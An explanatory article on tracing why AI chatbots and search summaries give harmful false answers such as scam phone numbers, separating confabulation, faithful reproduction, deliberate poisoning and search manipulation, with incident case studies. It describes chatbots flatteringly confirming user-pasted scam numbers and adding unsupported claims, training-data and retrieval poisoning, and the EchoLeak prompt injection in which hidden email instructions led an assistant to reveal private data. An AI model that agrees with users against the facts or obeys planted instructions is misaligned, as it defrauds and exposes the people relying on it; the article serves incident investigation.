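# Finding the cause of a harmful AI answer: invention, poisoning, search manipulation or bad data

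## How a false statement gets into an AI answer

AI chatbots and AI search summaries answer questions in prose, where a search engine once returned only a list of links. Some answers are false, and some false answers cost people money by giving a customer-service number that reaches a scammer, linking to a counterfeit shop, or stating a refund rule that does not exist. Many people see AI answers without choosing to. Google reports that more than two billion people encounter AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and got a summary for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, compared with 9.5% of the rest.

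When an AI answer does harm, the model may have made the content up (confabulation) or accurately repeated something bad that it had learned or found (faithful reproduction). Someone may also have planted material to change what AI systems say (deliberate poisoning), or pushed a page higher in search results than it merits (search manipulation). The user may see the same sentence in every case. To tell the causes apart, an investigator has to know the route from question to answer, because false content can enter at several points along it. We can follow that route with a simple question typed into a chatbot that can search the web: "What is this airline's phone number?"

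### Training

The part of a chatbot that writes text is a large language model, which consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called the model weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, has it predict each next token (a short word or a piece of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The trained model contains the weights but not the text. It may still be able to reproduce a sentence that occurred thousands of times word for word, but a phone number from three web pages may have left only a faint trace or none.

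Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, text generated by other models, and possibly some user data. It cleaned the data with methods that included removing duplicates and automatic classification. Neither method would ordinarily detect that a phone number listed for an airline belongs to someone else. If enough scam pages list the same wrong number, the model can learn it during training and repeat it without looking anything up. A page that was correct when written can cause the same error after the airline changes its number.

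The training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data stops, matters to an investigator because the model cannot have learned in its main training a number that first appeared later. The cutoff dates that developers publish need careful reading, though. The April 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6: a training data cutoff of January 2026, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of August 2025, up to which its knowledge is most extensive. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only August 2025, as the date up to which the company trained the model. A scam page from November 2025 could therefore have been in the training data according to the overview, but not according to the help page.

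### Searching

When the user asks about the airline, the system may or may not run a search. Google tells developers that its Gemini models analyse the prompt, determine whether a search could improve the answer, write one or more queries if so, and work from the results. If the system doesn't search, the number can come only from the model's weights or from text already in the conversation.

The AI usually writes its own search queries. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider, and may send narrower ones after seeing the first results. It can also add a rough location inferred from the user's IP address. Google's AI features use "query fan-out", in which the model issues several related queries at once. In Google's example, a question about a weedy lawn also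 produces a search for the best herbicides. The airline question might become a search for a reservations line in one country. The query affects which pages the AI finds, so a poor one can lead it to a page with a false phone number.

Stored memory can also shape the query. Some chatbots keep notes about a user between conversations, and OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may use saved memories when it rewrites a question as a search query. For example, if a user who once mentioned being vegan asks for restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan ones. If a user pasted a fraudulent "airline helpline" number into a chat last month and the system saved it, the number could appear in today's query or go directly into the material the model uses to write its answer.

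A search engine looks up a query in its index, a stored record of pages already visited by its crawlers (programs that follow links from page to page), and then ranks the matching pages. Google's index covers hundreds of billions of pages. Its AI features use the same index and core ranking systems as its ordinary search, so a scam page that ranks well for the airline's name plus "phone number" can also end up in the AI answer. The airline's main number probably appears on many reliable pages. A narrower question, such as which number to call to correct a misspelt name on a ticket, may fall into a data void, where little reliable material exists and whatever anyone has published dominates the results. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google acknowledged that such gaps can bring up lower-quality information and said it had limited AI Overviews on searches of this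 kind.

An investigator who repeats the search by hand may never see the page the model used. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were absent from the first page of ordinary results shown beside them. They take this as a sign that Google selects sources for its summaries by a separate mechanism. Fan-out could produce a similar pattern without a separate mechanism, because each extra query has its own first page of results.

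### Writing the answer

Fetching pages and giving them to the model is called retrieval. The pages can also come from outside the web. An airline's chatbot, for example, may retrieve from a document store, a private collection of help articles, where one outdated article is enough to produce a wrong number without any fraud. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, then assembles the context, which is all the text the model has when it writes its answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a template that combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and the material returned by tools such as web search. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists models that accept a million tokens, enough for a great many web pages, any one of which might contain the bad number.

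The user's own message can also bring a false statement into the context. Someone who has received a text message about a cancelled flight may paste in the scammer's number and ask, "Is this really the airline's refund line?" The number is then in the context before any search has run, and a model that tends to agree with its users may confirm it. Ezell and colleagues point out that training on users' ratings can encourage this tendency, since people sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a correct one.

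Next, the model generates the answer token by token, and each token depends on both the weights and the whole context. You can't tell from the finished sentence which of them supplied the digits. If neither contains a phone number for this airline, the model can still write one, because it has learned what phone numbers look like, including their length, prefixes and spacing. In that case, the wrong number was introduced during generation.

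In mixed cases, a retrieved page may correctly list two airlines' numbers, and the model may give the first airline the second one's number. The number came from the page, but the model introduced the error when it wrote the answer. Google warns of such errors when it says that AI Mode, its conversational search feature, may misinterpret web content or miss context.

Finally, the chatbot displays the answer with its citations. Google's developer interface returns the queries the model wrote, the titles and addresses of the web sources, and a table linking parts of the answer to those sources. In Google's example about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, the opening statement that Spain won is linked to one source and the next sentence to two. These links are useful leads, but they do not prove that the cited page contains the claim. OpenAI tells users that citations can be incomplete,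 outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open the source and check.

Xu and colleagues did that checking on 98,020 single claims from AI Overviews, comparing each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. The combined 11% is not a rate of confabulation. The team left out social media pages and could read only the visible part of paywalled ones, so some "unsupported" claims may rest on text the team did not read, and others may be true statements drawn from the model's weights. They also found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether the claims matched them. A wrong number can therefore appear beside a link to the airline's own website, and the link is weak evidence that the number came from there.

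The wrong number could therefore have entered at any of five points: the model weights, retrieved text, stored memory, the user's own message, or generation. Finding the entry point narrows down the cause but doesn't always identify it. For example, a retrieved scam page may have been written for AI systems, for human searchers, or for nobody in particular.

### Incident reports and the people who write them

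Most of what the public knows about harmful answers comes from incident reports. The usual definitions are those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

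- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and near misses count as hazards. The airline answer is therefore an incident if the caller pays the scammer, and a hazard if the caller grows suspicious and hangs up. Indirect harm is enough, so the event qualifies whether the model made the number up or copied it from a page, and a correct classification may not identify the cause.

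The phrase "incident report" can mean either a published account filed in a database or a formal notice from a company to an authority, such as the European Union's AI Act requires for serious incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, used the phrase in the first sense from early on. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the reports are articles from the popular, trade and academic press, and 18 of them make up the single entry on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

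Journalists write most of the first sort. They can usually see the answer, often as a screenshot, interview the person who lost money, and look at web pages as they stand some days later, but they can rarely see the queries, the ranking at the time or the context. The volunteer databases have the same limits because they draw mainly on news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports for the two most prominent. Writing as editors in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) say that reports often lack technical facts, some of which nobody can recover. In one of the classification schemes they describe, annotators mark each technical cause as known or only potential. The database's definition of an incident includes "alleged" harm and near misses, so it would count the suspicious caller who hangs up as an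 incident, while the OECD would count the same case as a hazard.

Automated monitors are one step further removed from the event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and that another model writes the summary and the type of harm from three articles. The OECD does not verify the articles' content. One entry produced this way is OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers*. Its generated reasoning says that the numbers were displayed and that losses followed, but not how the numbers got into the answers.

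Companies can see far more. A user who complains to OpenAI can include a conversation identifier, which Ezell and colleagues note lets the company find the logs. But one company may not hold all the relevant records. If a chatbot's developer buys search results from an outside provider, the developer can know which pages came back and the provider can know why they ranked. Even full records do not guarantee an explanation. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company had all its own data but could say only that several changes "may have played a part". Regulators depend largely on the records that companies have kept and hand over.

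### What each cause calls for

The cause matters because different causes need very different repairs. If the model made the number up, the developer needs to teach it to abstain, which means declining to answer when it lacks the information. Anthropic tests for this by asking models factual questions on 41 subjects without web access and marking each answer right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also gave slightly more wrong answers, so answering more questions correctly does not by itself make a model better at abstaining. This kind of abstention does little against a scam page, because the page puts an answer in the model's context.

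If the number is stored in the model's weights, the developer can filter it out of the training data, but that helps only the next model it trains. Developers can also edit weights directly, but Ezell and colleagues cite work in which some edits noticeably worsened performance on other tasks. If the number comes from a page on the open web, a search engine can delist the page or lower its ranking. Google's spam policies already prohibit mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses, but removing a page from Google's index does not affect a chatbot that uses another index. A bad article in a company's document store is easier to fix because its owner can correct or delete it. A user can delete a false memory saved by the chatbot. If the number came from the user's own message, there may be no earlier source to correct, and the remedy is for the chatbot to check the number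 against the airline's website before confirming it.

A wrong diagnosis leaves the fault in place. If the airline's false number is on a scam page and the developer responds by training the model to decline when unsure, the page stays up and the next search can fetch it. If the number is stored in the model's weights and the search engine delists the page, the chatbot can keep giving it out whenever it answers without searching.

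## The four causes and what separates them

Confabulation is content the model produced with no source in its training data, the retrieved pages, stored memory or the user's message. If the airline's wrong number appeared in none of these, the model confabulated it. In faithful reproduction, the model accurately repeats false or fraudulent material that it learned or retrieved.

Deliberate poisoning means planting material in training data, a document store or web pages to change what an AI system says. For example, a fraudster might publish fifty question-and-answer pages so that chatbots pick up a false number. Search manipulation means making a page rank higher than it merits, whether the target is human searchers or AI systems. Google's spam policies include examples such as buying links, hiding white text on a white background, and filling a page with lists of phone numbers that add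 little value. People who do this don't always mean harm; a travel agency may only want bookings.

Many scam, spam and false pages reach AI systems although nobody aimed them at AI. These pages make up the polluted web. When a model repeats one accurately, that counts as faithful reproduction, whatever the page's author intended.

| Cause | Entry point | Did anyone intend harm? | Aimed at | Did the model repeat its source accurately? | Repair |
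|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Generation | No | Nobody | It had no source for the claim | Train the model to abstain, or make it check |
| Deliberate poisoning | Model weights or retrieved text | Usually, though a researcher may plant a harmless test | AI systems | Usually | Remove the planted material and block the way it got in |
| Search manipulation | Usually retrieved text | Sometimes; the aim may only be traffic | Human searchers, AI systems or both | Usually | Delist the page or lower its ranking |
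| Faithful reproduction | Model weights or retrieved text | Depends on who made the source | Depends on who made the source | Yes | Correct or remove the source; filter it from future training data |

### Route and intent

More than one of these four causes can apply to the same answer. The fifty planted pages are deliberate poisoning, and a chatbot that correctly repeats the number on them is also reproducing bad data. If the fraudster bought links to raise the pages in search results, that is search manipulation too, so three of the four causes apply.

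The four causes can all apply because they cover two different questions: how the false content reached the answer, and who put it there and why.

If the chatbot's logs include a retrieved page with exactly the same false number as its answer, the investigator knows the number came from that page. But the logs don't show who wrote the page. The author could be a fraudster targeting chatbots, a fraudster targeting people who search the web, or a travel blogger who copied the number from an unreliable source. To tell which, the investigator needs evidence from outside the AI system, such as earlier versions of the page and whatever else its owner has published.

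"Hallucination", in the sense of a model making something up, describes how the content got into the answer, while "poisoning" describes a person's purpose. One incident can therefore need two findings, and the evidence for one may be much better than for the other. An investigator can reasonably conclude that the chatbot accurately repeated a retrieved page and that the author's purpose is unknown. Only hallucination settles both questions at once, because content with no source has no author whose purpose needs explaining.

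Google's spam policies put manipulating rankings and manipulating AI answers under one heading. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that the policies cover AI answers, and that the clarification added no new rules. This is enough for a search engine, which can demote the page either way, but an investigator who reads that a page "violated Google's spam policies" still doesn't know whether anyone was trying to influence an AI system.

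### One number, four histories

Imagine that four people ask four chatbots how to correct a misspelt name on a ticket. Each chatbot replies, "Call the airline's name-correction desk on 555-0142." The airline has no such desk, and all four people reach the same fraudster and lose money. The number got into the answers in different ways:

- Ana's chatbot had no source and made the number up. The fraudster noticed that the chatbot kept giving it out, and leased the line.
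- Ben's chatbot retrieved one of the fifty pages that the fraudster had written for AI systems.
- Chloe's chatbot retrieved an older page that the fraudster had built for human searchers and pushed up the rankings with bought links, without a thought for chatbots.
- Dev's chatbot learned the number in training from an honest travel guide. The airline did once have the desk, but closed it and gave up the line, and the fraudster took the line over.

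Someone who has only the four answers can call the airline and learn that the number is wrong, then call the number and reach a fraudster. Neither call shows how the number got into any of the answers. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Here all four causes lead to exactly the same words, so the words don't change the odds.

Real answers often contain a little more detail. If an answer includes an odd phrase that also appears word for word on a scam page, copying is much more likely than invention. But the observer has to look beyond the answer to find that page, and even with a match couldn't tell Ben's case from Chloe's.

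An observer who guesses the cause from the text alone will mostly repeat what they already expected. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. They give five plausible causes: poisoned data in the model's fine-tuning (extra training that adapts it to a task), a corrupted entry in the document store, a prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads), a model update, and a weakness in the controls on the assistant's tools. They rightly warn that a regulator who sees only inputs and outputs will reach a less certain conclusion than the firm or the model's developer. But their list omits a model that made its claims up and one that accurately repeated an ordinary fraudulent page. An investigator who relied on the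 list could blame an attacker because they hadn't considered these explanations.

### What "hallucination" has meant

A journalist might write that any of these four chatbots "hallucinated". Whether that names a cause depends on what the journalist means by the word, which researchers have also used in many senses.

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and collected 333 records that defined "hallucination" or took a definition from another paper. They found no consistent meaning. In computer vision around 2000, the word described something useful, because a program that "hallucinated" plausible extra pixels could sharpen a blurry image. Within machine translation alone, some authors used it for "fluent but irrelevant" output and others for "abnormal and unrelated" output.

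These differences affect the diagnosis. A 2021 definition in the collection covers language models' tendency to generate false statements, which includes all four phone numbers. A 2023 definition covers inaccurate outputs that are unfaithful to the training data, which excludes Dev's because his chatbot repeated its training data correctly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a separate audit of 103 papers and 171 practitioners that also found that the definition had drifted.

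Many writers wanted a different word from "hallucination", partly because AI has no senses to deceive and partly because the metaphor stigmatises mental illness. Maleki and colleagues suggest three alternatives, including "fact fabrication" and "stochastic parroting". Literally, parroting means repeating what one has heard, which is closer to faithful reproduction than to making things up.

Loose use of the word "hallucination" has hidden real differences in cause. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) collected errors from 14 language models, all now old, and called them all hallucinations. It then searched training corpora (large collections of text) to see whether they contained the correct fact, an incorrect one, or neither. When models recommended software packages missing from Python's public index, between 38% and 72% of the missing names turned up in the corpora, depending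 on the model. The 72% is only 21 of 29 names, and for most models the study had to search a public corpus that may differ from the real training data. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the figure was 38% (28 of 73). Even so, many names that looked invented had appeared in text before.

The influential *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "hallucination" for two kinds of error: "factuality" errors, where an answer conflicts with the real world or can't be checked against it, and "faithfulness" errors, where an answer departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that this confuses where an error came from with the standard for judging it. If the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, the answer is true but unfaithful to the text.

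Later definitions of "hallucination" still differ on cases like Dev's and Ben's. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treats factual correctness as a separate matter. In its example, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is false after the Paris games, but it matches what the model learned, so *HalluLens* doesn't count it as a hallucination, and wouldn't count Dev's number either. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction.

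*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) requires evaluators to state what they treat as the truth and which source takes priority when sources conflict. The verdict depends on those choices. Ben's chatbot hallucinated if the standard is the real world, but not if it is the retrieved pages. The definition is useful for comparing tests of AI models, but it can't identify a cause, because the verdict on Ben's answer changes with the standard while the way the answer was produced stays the same.

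"Confabulation" also has conflicting definitions, even in two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. Asked the same medical question repeatedly, a model might name the right drug target one time and a wrong one the next. They exclude answers that are consistently wrong because of bad training data. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for a confident error that survives every rewording of the question they try, and call an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion". If Dev's chatbot gave the same wrong number however he phrased the question, that would be a confabulation for Kim and colleagues but not for Farquhar and colleagues. Under Kim and colleagues' definition,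 trying more rewordings can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but can't change it back.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination. Twenty-three said researchers should separate confident errors from answers where the model admits uncertainty, and four said their own work did so. The term is also still used loosely. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Šekrst (2026) first describes hallucinations as false outputs presented as reliable, then cites a definition under which a true statement can qualify if its source material doesn't fully support it.

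Companies can benefit from this ambiguity. In a May 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*, Google responded to a run of absurd search summaries by saying that the feature generally doesn't "hallucinate" or make things up as other AI products might. Google admitted in the same post that a small number of summaries misinterpreted web pages and presented inaccurate information. Bang and colleagues would call that hallucination, so Google's denial holds only in the narrower sense of inventing something from nothing.

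### Cases near the edges

Suppose a chatbot makes up a web address for the airline's refund page, and a criminal later registers it. Ravichander and colleagues note that invented software package names create a similar security risk. The chatbot's original answer is still a confabulation after the criminal buys the address. The purchase changes what visitors find at the address but not what the chatbot says, so it isn't deliberate poisoning. Once the site is live, other chatbots can retrieve it. If they repeat the address, they are faithfully reproducing a fraudulent page, so two identical answers given a few months apart can have different causes.

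The age of a page's text can help rule out poisoning. A spam page written in 2015 and never changed can't have been an attempt to poison ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. A chatbot that repeats the page's phone number is repeating bad data from the web, and there may also have been search manipulation if the owner inflated the page's ranking. The number itself must be old, because the owner of an old page could have added it last week. A spammer could also have written an old page to target AI-selected answers in search results. Google says that featured snippets, an established search feature that extracts key information from web pages, also use AI systems.

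Satire is harder to classify. The best-known absurd summary answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had written seriously about the question, which made it a data void, and Google said the summary "faithfully linked" to one of the few sites that had tackled it. Faithful reproduction is a better finding here than confabulation because the false statement did exist in a source, even though the satirist never meant it and only the AI presented it as advice. Google's repair also fits this finding, since the company limited satire and humour in its summaries and improved its detection of nonsensical questions.

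A model that misquotes a good page is confabulating, even though the right information was in its context. This is easy to see if the model swaps two digits. It is less obvious when the model takes another airline's number from a correct page, because every digit then has a source, even though the claim that the number belongs to this airline has none. The test therefore has to apply to the whole claim rather than to a string of characters. Similarly, some of the package names that Ravichander and colleagues traced were correct inside a particular project but wrong as something to install from the public index. Errors of this kind can be common when a model works from supplied text. The team examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the better models and found that 83% came from mishandling the text, while 17% introduced an outside fact.

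The four causes don't cover everything. When a user pastes in a scammer's number for an airline's refund line and the model endorses it, the model hasn't invented, learned or retrieved the number, so the finding should name the user's message as the entry point. Investigators should assess the endorsement separately. If the model only repeated that this is the refund line, it passed on the scammer's claim. If it added, with no supporting source, that the number appears on the airline's website, it confabulated that detail. There was no poisoning, because the scammer was trying to deceive a person rather than a model.

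### Does intent matter, and is there ever one cause?

The purpose behind a page doesn't change the victims' losses or the immediate repair. Ben and Chloe lost the same amount of money, and in both cases the obvious repair is to remove the page. An investigator with little time should therefore establish the route first.

Purpose matters more for what happens afterwards. A fraudster who targets chatbots has a reason to replace a deleted page with one worded to get past whatever caught the first. The owner of an abandoned spam page probably won't replace it. Some rules also depend on purpose. Google defines cloaking as showing search engines and users different content "with the intent to manipulate search rankings", and its rule on mass-produced pages depends on their primary purpose. Investigators can't observe intent directly, so they have to infer it from outward signs. When Google judges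 whether a publisher has hosted someone else's pages mainly to exploit its own good ranking, it considers the named author, the design and whether copies appear on other sites, and it warns that no single factor is necessary or sufficient.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026), a study of failures in groups of AI agents, argues that tools built for tracing an attacker's poison work badly for locating ordinary failures. Tracing poison means looking for a small set of harmful sources, while locating an ordinary failure means looking for the point where the system first went wrong. This is a further argument for investigating intent, but a weaker one than it seems, because the difference between a bad source and a bad step is a matter of route. A method that can trace the planted page Ben's chatbot read should in principle also trace the page Chloe's chatbot read, although that page's author never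 thought about AI.

The other objection comes from safety engineering, where investigators expect an accident to have a chain of contributing factors and no single cause. Ezell and colleagues bring this approach to AI agents, drawing on methods from fields such as aviation. They sort the factors into three groups:

- System factors are features of the AI system that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding.
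- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, and include the task, the available tools and the information the system receives.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the model has a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of the harm, and system and contextual factors help to produce them. In Ben's case, the scaffolding didn't check phone numbers against the airline's own site (a system factor), someone had planted a page in a data void (a contextual factor), and the model didn't notice that the page had nothing to do with the airline (a cognitive error). Ben might have kept his money if any one of these had been different.

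The planted page was therefore only one cause of Ben's loss, and the missing check that let its false number through was another. The four causes describe only where a false statement came from, which can have a definite answer however long the chain of events is. A good investigation reports both the source of the false statement and the missing check.

The three groups alone don't separate the four causes, because they sort factors mainly by where they arise. Ezell and colleagues list both poisoned and merely false training data as system factors, although only poisoning requires someone to have planted the data. They accept that the boundaries between categories are unclear, and advise choosing the category that best helps identify a fix.

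Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. Security researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The harmful text came in through an inbox that the assistant could search, and it was written to change the assistant's behaviour. This was deliberate poisoning without harmful intent. It did not involve faithful reproduction, because the email contained a command to follow rather than a false statement to repeat. Without Microsoft's internal records, Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or recognised them and complied anyway.

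## How incident reports come to name the wrong cause

People who write about a harmful AI answer usually lack the records that would show where its content came from, but they often name a cause anyway. In four cases from 2024 to 2026, we can compare the causes writers named with what anyone had observed.

### The Facebook number that came from a search

In May 2024 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a chatbot had sent Dave Gaudreau, a former Manitoba politician, to a scammer. Gaudreau wanted help moving his Facebook account to a new phone. Facebook has no telephone support, but his wife found a supposed support number online, according to *Who Is Liable* (2024), a review of the case by the law firm Gardiner Roberts. Gaudreau was suspicious, so he asked Meta AI, the chatbot inside Facebook Messenger, about the number. The chatbot replied that the number "is indeed a legitimate Facebook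 support number" and that Meta listed it as a contact. He called, and the scammers used his PayPal account to buy a $500 gift card.

Willison (2024), in *Man caught in scam*, called the reply "a total hallucination". He also explained that the victim had found the phone number through Google and pasted it in, but a reader who saw only that phrase would probably conclude that the model had invented the number.

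The model confirmed the number and added the claim that Meta listed it. That claim is a confabulation if the model had no source for it. But neither Willison nor the law firm mentions whether Meta AI searched the web before replying. If it did, it may have read a scam page that presented the number as Meta's own. Meta did not settle the matter. According to heise's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*, the company told CBC that it had been unable to verify the false information and that Meta AI "can sometimes provide incorrect information".

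The scam is older than Meta AI. Michigan Public (2017) carried a report on a fake Facebook support line in Google's results, when Americans searched for "Facebook customer service" about 27,000 times a month. Training Meta AI not to confirm that phone numbers are genuine would have protected Gaudreau, but not someone who found the same number and called it without asking a chatbot.

### Alex Rivlin's cruise hotline

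In August 2025 Alex Rivlin searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer-service number. He called the number highlighted in the AI Overview and reached an impostor who knew the prices and pickup points of the cruise line's shuttles in Venice. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two more charges, both fraudulent, appeared on his card the next day.

Most of the evidence about the number's origin is in The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025). The reporter and Mike Blumenthal, who analyzes how consumers search, found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. A web forum also linked it to several lines. OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had cited for the number seemed to have since disappeared. So the number was on the web, and ChatGPT very probably retrieved it from there. Rivlin's AI Overview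 probably got it the same way, although the article does not identify the pages behind that summary.

None of this shows whether the scammers were writing for AI systems, and they had good reason to write for people. A year earlier, Ovide (2024), in *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found what looked like impostors of Delta and Coinbase in Google's "People also ask" box. She also reported that a group of search specialists took about 22 minutes to get a fake business number into a prominent spot in the results.

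Other accounts of the fake numbers soon followed. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) came out on 18 August. The OECD's automated monitor has an entry from the same day and another from 19 August, OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud*. The AI Incident Database filed the case as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187*. A fraud blogger later retold it in Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*. They explain the false numbers in different ways:

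| Account | Explanation | Support offered for it |
|---|---|---|
| Android Authority | AI error: tools that are "confidently incorrect" | Earlier mistakes by AI Overviews, such as getting the year wrong |
| OECD, 18 August | No mechanism, only "unverified AI-generated content" | None |
| OECD, 19 August | Malicious manipulation through "prompt injection attacks" | None |
| AI Incident Database | "False or misleading information", with fraud and lack of capability as secondary labels | A machine's classification of the Washington Post article |
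| Frank on Fraud | "AI search poisoning" | A later investigation of fake airline numbers |

Both OECD entries concern fake customer-service numbers in Google's AI answers, but they differ on the cause, so a researcher counting attacks on AI systems would include one and leave out the other. The entries may draw on different articles, since neither names Rivlin and the second also covers publishers' loss of web traffic.

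"Prompt injection" fits the known facts worst, because a page that lists a false hotline contains a false statement and no hidden instructions. "AI error" also fits poorly, because a model getting the year wrong by itself doesn't explain how one scammer's number reached two companies' products and a web forum. Android Authority's article also includes at least one case of another kind, a Reddit user's complaint that an AI Overview was sending one company's customers to a client of his. That story involved no scammer, and the summary may have confused two businesses.

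The blogger's explanation is the most plausible of the five, but it is still a guess. The researchers he cites found planted numbers for airlines, which makes planting more likely in Rivlin's case too. They did not examine the pages that listed Rivlin's number.

### The fake Russell & Bromley shops

The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The larger retailer Next absorbed it, and its official website disappeared. Later that year, the scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags. ChatGPT suggested products with prices and links to its sources. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* reports that some links led to fraudulent copies of the retailer's site. The copies took payment for goods that never arrived.

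The Guardian reported the finding and quoted Anna Jones of Ask Silver. According to Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending "Products" That Are Just Scams*, Jones said in the interview that it was possible someone had poisoned the model by slipping malicious content into its training data. In Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*, this became "Researchers suspect". But *'Poisoned' AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, Ask Silver's joint statement with National Trading Standards, a consumer-protection body for England and Wales, begins by stating as fact that criminals are poisoning ChatGPT and other models.

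The statement cites Ask Silver's screenshots of the sites and of an AI conversation, along with its data indicating that the sites received hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. It also cites a 2025 paper by Alexandra Souly and colleagues on how few malicious documents an attacker needs to poison a model during training. The screenshots and visitor numbers show that ChatGPT recommended the sites. The paper is evidence about whether such an attack is feasible, but it can't show that anyone carried one out on ChatGPT.

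Ask Silver's observations suggest retrieval, because ChatGPT showed the fake shops as sources. *ChatGPT Returned Links to Convincing Fake Retail Sites*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, says that OpenAI responded by removing the pages from ChatGPT's index. That would keep ChatGPT from retrieving the pages but would not fix poisoned weights. Android Authority instead reports that OpenAI took down the sites themselves, which would normally be up to the companies hosting them.

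Jones also offered a simpler explanation that doesn't require an attack on a model. Shoppers were still looking for a brand that no longer had a website, and scammers exploited this data void by setting up fake shops for them to find. This explanation is incomplete, because Ask Silver also found copies of Dunelm, a home-furnishings retailer that still has a website. Even so, the best-supported finding is that ChatGPT accurately passed on links to fraudulent pages it had retrieved. It is unknown whether the scammers also meant to target chatbots.

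If they did, that would also be deliberate poisoning, but not the kind that Jones raised or that Souly and colleagues studied. Landymore conflates the two by following Jones's remark about training data with the story of a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to repeat a false boast by publishing a blog post.

### The stolen crypto wallet

*Threat hunt uncovers AI-lured crypto wallet theft* (2026), by the security company Sophos, describes a theft from an employee of a 25-person firm in Ohio. The employee was using a personal device to connect a hardware wallet, a small device that protects cryptocurrency, to a browser wallet. A link from ChatGPT led to a fake setup page that captured the wallet credentials, and the thief took the cryptocurrency.

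Sophos states that an attacker "poisons ChatGPT results with a malicious link". The evidence it describes is the employee's timestamped browser history, which it says reveals "the full attack path, from a ChatGPT search" to the fake page. This is good evidence that the employee went from ChatGPT to the thief's site, but any poisoning would have happened before the search, and a browser history can't show why ChatGPT supplied the link. ChatGPT may have retrieved a page that the thief wrote for AI systems, or an ordinary phishing page that ranked well. It could also have made up a plausible address that the thief had already registered.

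Sophos may have seen the conversation and its citations too, but it doesn't mention them. It advised its customer to reset the wallet's credentials and treat AI answers as unverified. That advice is sound whatever the cause, so for the immediate response Sophos didn't need to find out whether "poisons" was the right word.

### Labels for the outcome, and room for one cause

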